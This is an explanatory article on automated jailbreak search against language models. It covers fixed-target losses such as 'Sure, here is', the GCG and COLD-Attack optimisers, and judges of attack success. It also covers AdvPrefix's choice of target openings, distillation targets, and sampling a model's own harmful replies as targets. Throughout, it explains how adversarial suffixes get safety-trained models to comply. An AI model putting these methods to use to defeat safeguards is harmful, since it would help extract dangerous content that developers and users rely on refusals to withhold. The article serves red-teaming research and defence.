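# Using a Model's Own Sampled Responses as Targets in Adversarial Prompt Search

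## What does an automated search for adversarial prompts optimise?

Companies that release large language models train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with cybercrime or making weapons. Some prompts, called jailbreaks, still get the model to answer such requests. Researchers look for jailbreaks through testing called red teaming, so that developers can fix the weaknesses before someone exploits them. Much of this testing is done by hand, which is slow. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, argued that the main reason to automate the search is that people working by hand cannot cover the range of unusual situations a model will meet.

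An automated search for adversarial prompts tries to improve a score. The search can't directly compute the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, because a request has too many possible harmful answers to add up their probabilities. Most programs since 2023 have instead optimised the probability that the reply begins with a hand-written opening such as "Sure, here is". Newer methods base the target on the tested model's own replies. The argument for them is based on the limits of what a hand-written opening can measure.

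### The probability of a reply

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole reply $y = (y_1, \dots, y_M)$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} p(y_m \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{m-1})$$

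Every factor depends on the tokens before it, so the first few words of a reply affect the odds of everything after them.

Suppose a toy model has been trained to refuse to write limericks, and someone asks it for one about a cat. It can give only three replies. With probability 0.90 it refuses, with probability 0.08 it writes "Sure, here is a limerick" and stops, and with probability 0.02 it writes the same opening followed by five rhyming lines. A real model spreads its probability over vastly more replies, but testers do see all three kinds.

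*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained versions of two small open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, with versions that had no such training. On harmful answers, the trained and untrained models' probabilities differed mostly in the first few tokens. The trained Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. Such openings can prevent many harmful answers even without safety training. The untrained Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue.

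Prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply, can also elicit harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the trained models with the start of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. They attribute this to the training examples people write, which hardly ever begin to comply and then refuse. Reinforcement learning does not correct this, because a model that always refuses from the first word never produces the half-compliant replies that the training would penalise. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still starts from this explanation, and proposes a training method that spreads the effect of safety training over a longer stretch in which the model assesses the request.

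### The fixed-target loss

If refusal depends so heavily on the first few tokens, a search might succeed by changing only those. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built their method on this idea. They leave the user's request $q$ as it is and append an adversarial suffix $s$, a run of extra tokens that the search adjusts while the model's weights stay unchanged. They also choose a target response $y^{*}$ before the search begins and never change it, which makes it a fixed target. The search then looks for the suffix with the lowest loss:

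$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y^{*} \mid q \oplus s) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(y^{*}_m \mid q \oplus s,\; y^{*}_1, \dots, y^{*}_{m-1})$$

The sign $\oplus$ means that one text follows the other. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the target, which is zero when the model is certain to begin its response with the target and grows as the target becomes less likely. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) still use this loss three years later in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*.

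Zou and colleagues chose an affirmative opening that repeats the request as their target, expecting that a model that began this way would go on to answer. They also considered a complete harmful answer and the single token "Sure". A complete answer would tie the search to one wording when many would do, and some of the others might be more probable under the model. It would also fit only one request, and they wanted a suffix that works on many. Targeting only "Sure" is too loose, because a suffix telling the model to ignore the request and tell a joke would also make that token likely.

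That expectation concerns a conditional probability. For the limerick model,

$$p(\text{limerick} \mid q \oplus s) = p(\text{opening} \mid q \oplus s) \times p(\text{limerick} \mid \text{opening},\, q \oplus s)$$

and the loss contains only the probability of the opening. Suppose the search comes across two suffixes, A and B (logarithms are natural):

| Prompt | Refusal | Empty "Sure" | Limerick | Opening "Sure, here is a limerick" | Loss |
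|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Request with suffix A | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Request with suffix B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

Both suffixes make the opening seven times as likely, so their losses are identical. A search guided by the loss therefore does not favour B, even though B raises the chance of a limerick to one half and A halves the small chance there was. The probability of an opening is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that start with it, wanted or unwanted (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024, *AdvPrefix*). Real models also produce the target opening without going on to give the wanted reply. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a reply that repeats the target word for word and then declines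 to help. Zhu and colleagues found that empty or off-topic answers were common on the newer models they tested.

The approach still often worked on the models of 2023. Zou and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests. With these suffixes, Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, complied with 99% of the requests, and Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 56%.

### Two ways of lowering the loss

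Tokens are discrete, so a search cannot lower the loss by adjusting a suffix in small, continuous steps. Testing every possible one-token change would also take too much compute. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 such changes, and testing each would require a separate run of the model.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the optimiser that Zou and colleagues introduced, uses gradients to shortlist token replacements in the suffix. It represents each suffix token as a list of zeros with a one in that token's place, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry. This gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if a different token stood in that position. GCG keeps the most promising replacements for each position, draws a random batch of single swaps from them, and runs the model on each to get the true loss. It adopts the one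 with the lowest loss and repeats the process from the new suffix.

Small differences in the search procedure can greatly affect how often it succeeds. AutoPrompt, an older method, differs from GCG mainly by picking one position first and trying swaps only there. Zou and colleagues used both methods to search for prompts that would make Llama-2-7B-Chat output exact harmful strings, with the same number of candidates per step. GCG succeeded on 57% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 3%.

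GCG suffixes usually look like gibberish, and a filter for improbable text catches them easily. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *COLD-Attack*, wanted readable ones. They borrowed a technique for generating text under constraints and gave up on handling tokens during the search at all. Their suffix is a grid of real numbers $\tilde{s}$, with one score for every vocabulary token at every position, and these scores can change smoothly. The search lowers a weighted sum $E$, called an energy, which combines the fixed-target loss with a penalty for text that does not read fluently and, in some settings, with terms for particular words or for closeness to the original request. Each step follows the gradient and adds random noise:

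$$\tilde{s}^{\,n+1} = \tilde{s}^{\,n} - \eta\, \nabla E(\tilde{s}^{\,n}) + \epsilon^{n}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon^{n}$ is the noise, which starts large so that the search can escape poor regions. A decoding procedure guided by a language model turns the scores into words only after the last step.

Guo and colleagues reported that their search took about 20 minutes per request on one graphics processor, compared with more than three hours for GCG. The suffixes were also far more natural. On Llama 2, their average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was about 25, compared with 5,740 for GCG. However, the search lowers the loss of a continuous stand-in for the suffix, and decoding it into text can undo some of that reduction.

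Neither optimiser requires the target to be "Sure, here is". If we replace $y^{*}$ with another text, either optimiser will search for a prompt that makes that text likely.

### Deciding whether an attack has worked

A low loss shows that the target has become likely. Whether the model then did what it should refuse to do is a separate matter, and someone or something has to read the reply to find out. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a judge as a function that takes a reply and the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A judge may be a person, a simple text-matching rule or another language model. The attack success rate is the average of its verdicts. For $N$ attack prompts $x_i$, a tested model $f$ and a judge $J$,

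$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(f(x_i),\, q_i\big)$$

where $q_i$ is the request behind prompt $x_i$. The judge gets $q_i$ because an attack can change the wording so much that the original intent is hard to recognise.

Early judges were crude; *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), for example, counted an attack as successful when the reply contained none of a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". By that test, 70% of the limerick model's replies to suffix A would count as successes, although only 1% contain a limerick. The gap is also large on real models. Guo and colleagues measured GCG's success rate on Mistral, another open model, as 100% by phrase matching and 42% with GPT-4 as the judge.

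Two sets of test requests recur throughout this literature, both from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG. The first is 500 harmful strings that the model must reproduce exactly. The second is a list of harmful instructions, where any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. Zou and colleagues describe 500 instructions, but Guo and colleagues count 520. Later papers mostly use the instructions, often a subset of 50 chosen to avoid near-duplicates.

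HarmBench is the broader set, with 510 harmful behaviours (400 text-only and 110 involving images) in categories that include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 for developing methods and 410 for testing them. They also supplied a judge, which they trained from Llama 2 13B. They fixed the length of the replies it reads because they had found that length alone could change phrase-matching success rates by up to 30%. The judge counts a clear attempt as a success even when the content is wrong, such as malicious code that would not run, because the aim was to measure whether a model complies separately from how capable it is.

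### Who can run such a search

GCG and COLD-Attack need the model's weights to compute gradients. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) calls this white-box access, as opposed to black-box access, where the attacker can only send prompts and read the replies. Developers have white-box access to their own models, and outsiders have it to any model whose weights are public. An attacker can still target a closed model indirectly with a transfer attack, finding a suffix on an open model and trying it on the closed one. Zou and colleagues did this in 2023 with several suffixes per request, counting a success if any worked. Their success rates were 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

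Those models are now out of date, and attack methods have changed. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, found that most published methods now need only black-box access. Many have a second language model rewrite the request until the target model complies, which takes less computation than a search over single tokens. Tests of recent commercial models use automated attacks on a large scale. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran four families of automated attacks against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models agreed.

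Researchers still use GCG to study open models. Najmuldeen and Mousavi used it to test whether a model becomes easier to attack when it uses more of its layers. They ran GCG on 50 requests from AdvBench and 50 from HarmBench, and scored the results with the HarmBench judge. With all layers in use, GCG succeeded on 28% of requests from each set against Llama 3 8B. Against the older Llama 2 7B, it succeeded on 54% of the AdvBench requests and 44% of the HarmBench requests.

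## What makes a target response harmful enough yet reachable?

A useful target response must lead to a harmful answer once the model begins with it, and some change of prompt must be able to make the model begin with it. Zhu and colleagues read 800 replies and showed that the usual opening, "Sure, here is", did badly on both requirements with the open models of 2024. They then built AdvPrefix, which picks a different opening for each request and each tested model. It scores every candidate on both requirements, and an opening that does well on one often does badly on the other.

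### A low loss with little success

Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with the usual fixed target against Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, using 50 requests from AdvBench, and labelled the 800 replies by hand. A successful reply had to comply, be complete and stay faithful to the request, meaning on topic, detailed and realistic. They sorted the failures into three kinds. A direct refusal declines from the start. An incomplete reply repeats the target and then stops or adds a disclaimer. An unfaithful reply discusses something else at length, for instance by moving the request into the plot of a video game. If the request were for a limerick about a cat, a reply of only "Sure, here is a limerick" would be incomplete, and three paragraphs on the history of the limerick would be unfaithful.

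Roughly 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but for different reasons. The breakdown below comes from their main experiment, where GCG adjusted a 20-token suffix and an automated judge scored the replies (in percent):

| Tested model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8 | 45.6 | 22.1 | 19.5 |
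| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 67.8 |

The search nearly always got Gemma 2 past an outright refusal, but the replies were usually of no use to an attacker. Existing judges often counted these replies as successes, and put the success rate on Gemma 2 as high as nearly 40%, compared with 10% by hand labeling. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because researchers developed those judges on replies from older models, which mostly either refused or complied.

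They then compared each reply with the final loss of the search that produced it. Searches that reached a lower loss led to fewer refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful replies, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Poor optimisation could not explain this, because when they prefilled the target, which amounts to a loss of zero, the refusals disappeared but the success rate still hardly rose. They call such an objective misspecified, because even a perfect search would often fail to get what the attacker wants.

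Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, had the same problem with Llama 2, which would repeat the target and then refuse. Their search kept finding prompts that contained part of the target text, which made the model more likely to repeat it. The loss then fell close to zero, leaving the search nothing more to optimize, even though the model would still refuse.

A suffix can also have a low loss even though the model never produces the target. *AmpleGCG* (2024) and *Don't Say No* (2024) both report that the suffix with the lowest loss is often not the most successful one, and both attribute this to the first token. For example, suppose one suffix gives the first token of a ten-token target a probability of 0.10 and each of the others 0.99, while a second suffix gives all ten tokens 0.79. Both have an average loss per token of about 0.24. If the model always picks its most likely next token,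 the second suffix produces the whole target, but the first probably produces a reply that starts with "Sorry" and continues from there.

This fault differs from the one Zhu and colleagues found and needs a different remedy. Giving the first token more weight in the loss would help a model start with the target, but it would not help with Gemma 2, which already started with the target and then failed to continue as intended.

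### Openings the model would not choose

The usual target also fixes a wording that may not suit the model. Llama 3 tends to begin its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". On one harmful request, Thompson and Sklar measured a probability of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ for "Here" and $8 \times 10^{-15}$ for "Sure", making "Here" 500 million times as likely. The corresponding negative log-likelihoods are 12.4 and 32.5, so a search that targets "Sure" starts with a loss about 20 higher on the first token alone.

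In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the loss on GCG's fixed target with the loss on the model's ordinary replies. When Llama 3 answered harmless requests, the loss on the first ten tokens of its own replies was between 0.04 and 0.24. The loss on GCG's target stayed well above that range even after the search had finished and the attack was working. It was still penalising the model for complying in words other than the target's.

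Zhu and colleagues call an objective like this overconstrained. To test the idea, they replaced "Sure, here is" with "Here is" and ran GCG on Llama 3 again. The final losses were lower, but the success rates stayed the same or improved only slightly. This makes sense, because dropping "Sure" makes the target easier to reach but has little effect on what the model does after reaching it.

### The ideal objective

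An attacker does not care which harmful reply the model gives. The ideal loss would therefore add up the probabilities of all of them. If $H(q)$ is the set of replies that a judge would accept as harmful answers to request $q$, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ideal}}(s) = -\log \sum_{y \in H(q)} p(y \mid q \oplus s)$$

The limerick model can give only one unwanted reply, the limerick, so we can compute this loss exactly. It is 3.91 for the request alone, 4.61 with suffix A and 0.69 with suffix B. The loss on the opening is the same for both suffixes.

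For a real model, $H(q)$ is far too large to list. A single answer with 20 places where either of two synonyms would do has more than a million versions. Sampling could estimate the sum, but it would take a great deal of computation. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, GCG tried 512 candidate suffixes in each of 1,000 steps. Sampling even 25 replies per candidate would take 12.8 million replies for one request, and early in the search nearly all of them would be refusals. Sampling would also provide no gradient to follow. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *NonTextual Target Attack* that a safety score applies to finished text, and the step from the model's probabilities to finished text is not differentiable.

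The probability of a given opening is much easier to obtain. One run of the model gives it exactly, without sampling, and it has a gradient. Zhu and colleagues therefore still targeted an opening but focused on choosing a better one.

### Two criteria that conflict

Their first criterion addresses misspecification. Let $h(o)$ be the probability that the model gives a complete and faithful harmful reply when its response is prefilled with a candidate opening $o$. They estimated $h(o)$ by having the tested model complete each opening 25 times and using a judge to count the harmful results.

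A target's value depends on how the model continues when the optimised suffix is in the prompt, but that suffix does not exist yet when the target is chosen. In one experiment that used a hand-written prompt in its place, success after prefilling correlated with the success of the eventual attack across four models and 50 requests. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) helps to explain why the match is only approximate. On Gemma 2, prefilling worked better when the prompt also contained a GCG suffix than when it contained a neutral one. So a suffix can affect the rest of the reply as well as the opening that the search optimised it for.

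The other criterion concerns reachability. It is the opening's negative log-likelihood under the prompt with which the search begins:

$$n(o) = -\log p(o \mid q \oplus s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting suffix. A low value means that the search has less far to go.

The conflict between the criteria comes from the way probabilities multiply. Adding a token $t$ to an opening multiplies its probability by a number no greater than one, so $n$ can rise but never fall. At the same time, if the prompt stays the same, the success rate of the shorter opening is an average over all its possible next tokens:

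$$h(o) = \sum_t p(t \mid o)\, h(o, t)$$

At least one of those longer openings must have at least the average chance of leading to a harmful continuation, and usually some have a much higher chance. A well-chosen extra token can therefore always maintain or raise that chance, but it makes the opening itself less likely. A badly chosen token can lower both probabilities. For example, "Sure, here is a limerick, but first" is probably less useful than the shorter "Sure, here is a limerick".

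Prefilling experiments show that a model can become much less likely to refuse once its response starts with a long harmful opening. Qi and colleagues found this in small models, as the previous section described. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) reports the same effect in more recent models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Prefilling the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals on AdvBench from about 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted longer prefills, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

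These figures probably overstate what an attacker gains. The prefilled text already contained harmful content because Zhang and colleagues took it from a model they had fine-tuned to comply. They also only searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so an incomplete or irrelevant continuation would have counted as not refusing.

### Combining the criteria

Zhu and colleagues combine the two criteria in a weighted sum and choose the opening with the highest score:

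$$\text{score}(o) = w \ln h(o) - n(o)$$

Here is how the choice depends on $w$ for a model that refuses to write limericks, with invented values for three openings:

| Opening | $h$ | $n$ | Score, $w=1$ | Score, $w=20$ | Score, $w=60$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: "Sure" | 0.1 | 5 | −7.3 | −51.1 | −143.2 |
| Medium: "Here is a limerick about a cat:" | 0.6 | 14 | −14.5 | −24.2 | −44.6 |
| Long: the medium opening plus the first line | 0.9 | 30 | −30.1 | −32.1 | −36.3 |

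The medium opening ranks first at $w = 20$, the value that Zhu and colleagues used, and the long opening ranks first at $w = 60$. The short opening ranks first only when $w$ is below about 5.

When $w = 1$, the score is the logarithm of $h(o)$ times the opening's probability. That product is roughly the chance that, without any search, the model would begin with this opening and go on to a harmful reply. "Sure" is the best of the three by this measure. A search will make the opening more likely, but it's less clear that it will make the rest of the reply more harmful, since the loss does not measure that. So it makes sense to set $w$ below 1, which gives less weight to how unlikely the opening was before the search.

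Zhu and colleagues tuned their weight on a validation set, but a crude model helps interpret it. Suppose the search shrinks every opening's negative log-likelihood from $n$ to $rn$ and leaves $h$ unchanged. The chance of a harmful reply through that opening is then $h e^{-rn}$. Its logarithm is $\ln h - rn$, and dividing by $r$ gives the score above with $w = 1/r$. A weight of 20 thus corresponds to a search that removes 95% of the initial negative log-likelihood. After such a search, the short, medium and long openings would lead to a limerick with probability 0.08, 0.30 and 0.20. With a stronger search that removes 98.3%, which corresponds to $w = 60$, the probabilities become 0.09, 0.48 and 0.55. A stronger optimiser therefore lets the attacker worry less about whether an opening is unlikely and favour one that commits the model.

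No real search shrinks all losses in proportion, but Zhu and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to success after prefilling when the optimiser is strong, for example when GCG optimises a long prompt. They kept $w$ fixed in all their experiments, so they did not test this.

Research on image classifiers offers some evidence that a weak optimiser needs an easy target. In this research, an attacker makes small changes to a picture's pixels so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compared three ways of choosing the wrong label: at random, the easiest to reach or the hardest. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, it approximated the easiest and hardest cases by sampling 100 labels. Its attack always succeeded, but harder labels required larger changes to the image. The straight-line distance between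 the original and altered images was 0.32 for the easiest label, 0.96 for a random one and 2.22 for the hardest. An older and quicker method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, succeeded every time with the easiest label, 2% of the time with a random one and never with the hardest.

An attacker who only wants a classifier to make a mistake can target the easiest wrong label. With a language model, however, the easiest alternative to a refusal may be "Sure" with no harmful content after it, so the attacker has to consider how harmful the target is as well as how hard it is to reach.

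Huang and colleagues state this trade-off without reference to openings. They define a reachable set $\Omega$, which contains every reply that the tested model would give to some permitted variant of the prompt, and look for the reply in it that a safety classifier considers most likely to be unsafe:

$$\max_{r} S(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r \in \Omega$$

Nobody can list $\Omega$ either, so they replace the constraint with a penalty on replies whose meaning is far from the model's current output. The result is again a weighted sum of harmfulness and reachability, but they measure reachability by similarity of meaning, whereas Zhu and colleagues use likelihood. The suffix has a maximum length, and raising that limit can enlarge $\Omega$ but never shrink it.

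### What better openings achieved

Zhu and colleagues changed only the target in GCG. The table gives success rates in percent, with the usual target to the left of each arrow and their selected opening to the right. In the last column, the search generated the entire 40-token prompt, which did not include the original request.

| Tested model | 20-token suffix | 40-token suffix | Whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
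| Llama 2 7B | 13.0 → 24.0 | 26.1 → 38.6 | 42.1 → 72.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8 → 54.6 | 16.4 → 69.7 | 14.1 → 79.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 → 45.0 | 16.5 → 53.5 | 47.0 → 58.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2 → 42.0 | 9.5 → 51.0 | 7.4 → 51.2 |

Success rose in every case. Doubling the suffix length gives the search more room to lower the loss, but on the three newer models this barely changed the results with the usual target. With the selected openings, it added between 8.5 and 15 percentage points. So a stronger search was of little use on these models without a better target. Llama 2 gained from a longer suffix with either target. This is consistent with its failures, which were mostly outright refusals that a better search can reduce.

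The gains came from different sources on different models. On Llama 3, with a 20-token suffix, direct refusals fell from 45.6% to 23.7% and incomplete replies from 22.1% to 4.1%, but unfaithful replies hardly changed. On Llama 3.1, unfaithful replies rose from 18.1% to 33.0%. On Gemma 2, they fell from 67.8% to 35.0%, while direct refusals rose from 4.0% to 17.0%. The Gemma result fits the trade-off if the new openings committed the model more firmly but were harder to reach.

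Zhu and colleagues also tried four openings per request at once, with a loss that rewards the search for making any of them likely:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log \sum_{o \in O} p(o \mid q \oplus s)$$

This has the same form as the ideal loss but uses a few openings $O$ instead of all harmful replies. With a 20-token suffix, it raised success on Llama 3.1 from 45% to 60%. On the other three models, it changed success by at most two points in either direction. So most of the improvement over the usual target came from choosing one good opening.

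The same judge selected the openings and scored the final replies, so the method might have overfit to that judge. Zhu and colleagues checked the whole-prompt results with three other judges. On Llama 3, the rise was from 27.8% to 82.2% with the HarmBench judge and from 14.5% to 84.2% with StrongREJECT, which is designed to catch empty compliance, so the gain is not peculiar to one judge. It also carried over to AutoDAN, a search that writes more readable prompts, raising its success rate on Llama 3 from 5.2% to 77.9%.

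A reply counts as a success here if it meets the judge's standard, but it may not be dangerous. Another judge compared the replies with those of an uncensored model, which has had its safety training removed. The replies GCG elicited won about 10% of these comparisons when it used the usual target and 30% to 50% when it used the selected openings. Zhu and colleagues add that none of the tested models gave materially harmful information that was not already on the internet.

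They conclude that safety training taught the models to handle the familiar openings, but that this did not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Developers can respond by training on more openings. *INSEP* (2026), a defence for open models, trains on a pool of 86 affirmative openings, drawing one at random for each harmful prompt at every step, and tests the result on openings outside the pool. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests how far a defence can change $h$. Its tests prefilled between 5 and 25 tokens of the standard HarmBench target. Attacks succeeded 49.6% of the time on average against the original models and 21.7% against the defended ones. On three of the defended models, the rate never exceeded 5.5% and stayed steady as the opening grew longer. Against such a model, a longer opening would be harder to reach and would do little to raise the success rate.

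### Loosening the target

Instead of looking for a better opening, a search can be less strict about the exact words. Thompson and Sklar did this with distillation, a technique that trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. Here the student is the tested model. Its weights stay fixed, and only the prompt changes. The teacher is a copy of the same model that Thompson and Sklar fine-tuned on 2,500 harmful replies until it complied. It writes the beginning of an answer, $y_1, \dots, y_K$, and the search then tries to make the tested model's predictions match the teacher's at every position:

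$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}(s) = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{v} p_T(v \mid q, y_{<i}) \log p(v \mid q \oplus s, y_{<i})$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher's probability, $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<i}$ is the tokens before position $i$. The teacher is given only the request, while the tested model is also given the adversarial text. If the teacher assigns "guide" and "tutorial" equal probability at some position, making either one more likely lowers the loss. If the teacher puts all its probability on a single token at every position, the formula reduces to the fixed-target loss, averaged over the tokens. Thompson and Sklar still forced the first few tokens in the usual way and used distillation for the rest. In another version, they matched the two models' internal activations instead of their output probabilities.

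Thompson and Sklar reported success rates on AdvBench of 96.0% for Llama 2, 93.5% for Llama 3 and 95.4% for Microsoft's Phi-3, with GPT-4o as the judge. They compared the Llama 2 result with the 56% that Zou and colleagues had reported for GCG. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because Thompson and Sklar also used a different judge and improved the optimiser, which could insert and delete tokens, put text before the request as well as after it, and use longer prompts.

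Researchers disagree about whether using a teacher, a fine-tuned copy of the model, makes a target more reachable. Thompson and Sklar argue that the original model is more likely to be able to produce text that comes from such a copy. Zhu and colleagues reply that fine-tuning changes the weights while an attacker can change only the prompt, so the teacher may behave in ways that no prompt can bring about, in which case the loss will stop falling. They also note that a teacher that answers in many different ways may need many sampled answers to represent it. A single opening doesn't require those samples, and its likelihood under the tested model gives at least some indication of whether the search can reach it.

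Yang and colleagues took a simpler approach, called guiding. They put the target text into the prompt with an instruction to begin the reply with it, and computed the loss on only the first couple of tokens. The instruction specifies the format of the reply, and the shortened loss does not penalise small variations later on, such as an extra line break or a bold heading. They optimised one adversarial text on 20 HarmBench requests and tested it on 200. On Llama 3, success rose from 31.5% to 85.2%. Their GCG baseline already used "Here is" for this model, so the gain did not come from dropping "Sure".

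The two changes did not contribute equally:

| Version | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline GCG | 31.5% | 50.8% |
| Shortened loss only | 25.8% | 20.7% |
| Target in the prompt only | 51.0% | 81.7% |
| Both | 85.2% | 77.8% |

Shortening the loss did not help by itself, and it made results much worse on Llama 2. Writing the target into the prompt helped on both models, but this changes the attack prompt, so the comparison with GCG does not isolate the effect of a looser loss. Yang and colleagues also placed the adversarial text before the request instead of after it. The baseline was very unstable on Llama 3, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points over three runs.

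Yang and colleagues' success on Llama 2 seems at odds with Thompson and Sklar's finding that the model tended to start complying and then refuse when the prompt contained part of the target. A likely reason is that the two targets ended in different places. Yang and colleagues asked the model to continue as far as "Step 1", so a model that followed the instruction had already started on the answer. The HarmBench judge is also more lenient than a reader looking for complete and faithful replies.

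A search can also keep the whole target and give some of its tokens more weight. Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, weighted each token by its current loss, so the search concentrated on tokens that were still unlikely. These were mostly words that set the format of a reply, such as "sure" and "step". Thompson and Sklar similarly stopped rewarding the search for raising a token's probability past 0.6.

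### Targets chosen before the search

AdvPrefix selects its target openings before the search starts and does not revise them. Uncensored models write the candidate openings, but Zhu and colleagues used the tested model's probabilities to guide the wording. The tested model also determines both scores. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) criticises the method, arguing that the pool of openings stays fixed and that its members may still be unlikely under the tested model or contain little that relates to the request. The criticism about likelihood is fair, since a weight of 20 deliberately accepts some unlikely openings, but the one about content is weaker because the selection rule tests what the model writes after each opening.

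The estimates used to choose a target are also noisy. If an opening's true success rate after prefilling is 0.6, an estimate from 25 completions will typically be off by about 0.1. With $w = 20$, that error moves the score by about 3 points, enough to swap two similar candidates in the ranking. More completions would reduce the error, but Zhu and colleagues already describe the number of sampled replies as the method's main burden.

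A more basic difficulty is that $n(o)$ describes the model's behaviour under the starting prompt, but every change to the suffix changes which replies are likely. An opening that was out of reach at the start may become easy to reach halfway through, and AdvPrefix would not account for this. Drawing targets from the tested model's own replies during the search would keep them up to date. This is hard to do because a safety-trained model, as Zhu and colleagues observe, very rarely gives a harmful reply under ordinary sampling.

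## How does a search take its targets from the model's own responses?

*Dynamic Target Attack* (Xiu, Zeng et al., 2026) obtains harmful targets from a safety-trained model by sampling at a high temperature, which makes unusual replies more common, and by sampling again after every few changes to the suffix, when the model may already be less likely to refuse. The most harmful reply in each batch becomes the next target.

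Random sampling can sometimes elicit a harmful answer without any search. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the same weakness that prefilling exploits. If a sampled response happens not to start with a refusal, the model may go on to give the harmful answer. Xiu and colleagues use such responses as targets and search for a suffix that makes the model produce similar ones at the low temperatures people normally use.

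### One round of the search

The search starts from a random suffix and repeats the following steps:

1. It samples a batch of replies to the request with the current suffix, at a temperature of 2.0. These are texts that the model can already produce, at least occasionally.
2. A judge gives each reply a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, and the search keeps the reply $r^{*}$ with the highest score. Without this step, most targets would be refusals.
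3. The search cuts $r^{*}$ down to its first $L$ tokens, normally 20. Long replies sampled at this temperature tend to go astray, and the suffix has to steer the model from its first words.
4. The search holds the target still and adjusts the suffix for a few inner steps, using the continuous method from COLD-Attack. After each inner step it turns the suffix into words and samples a test reply at a temperature of 0.7. It stops if the judge scores that reply above a threshold. Otherwise, a new round begins with the adjusted suffix.

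The inner steps lower the same loss as a fixed-target search, but the target is the first $L$ tokens of $r^{*}$ and the loss is averaged over those tokens. The full objective also includes terms meant to keep the suffix fluent and free of refusal phrases.

To follow one round with the limerick model, we need to know how temperature changes its replies. Suppose it writes a reply in two stages. It first writes either a refusal (probability 0.90) or "Sure, here is a limerick" (0.10). After the "Sure" opening, it either stops (0.80) or writes the five rhyming lines (0.20). This gives the same three reply probabilities as before. A temperature of $T$ raises each option's probability to the power $1/T$, then rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 2.0, the power is a square root, so the chance of the "Sure" opening rises from 0.10 to 0.25 and the chance of continuing rises from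 0.20 to 0.33. The model now writes a limerick 8.3% of the time instead of 2%.

A batch of 30 replies would then contain about 22 refusals, five bare openings and three limericks. The judge scores the limericks highest, and the first 20 tokens of one of them cover the opening and the first line. This model always finishes a limerick it starts, so the shortened target has the same probability as the whole limerick. The target's total negative log-likelihood at ordinary temperature is 3.91.

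Suppose the inner steps try suffixes A and B from the first section. Suffix A raises the total to 4.61 and suffix B lowers it to 0.69, so the search selects B. The fixed target "Sure, here is a limerick" had the same loss with both. With B, a test reply at a temperature of 0.7 is a limerick about 61% of the time, so the search will probably stop soon. If it doesn't, the next batch of 30 will contain about 11 limericks.

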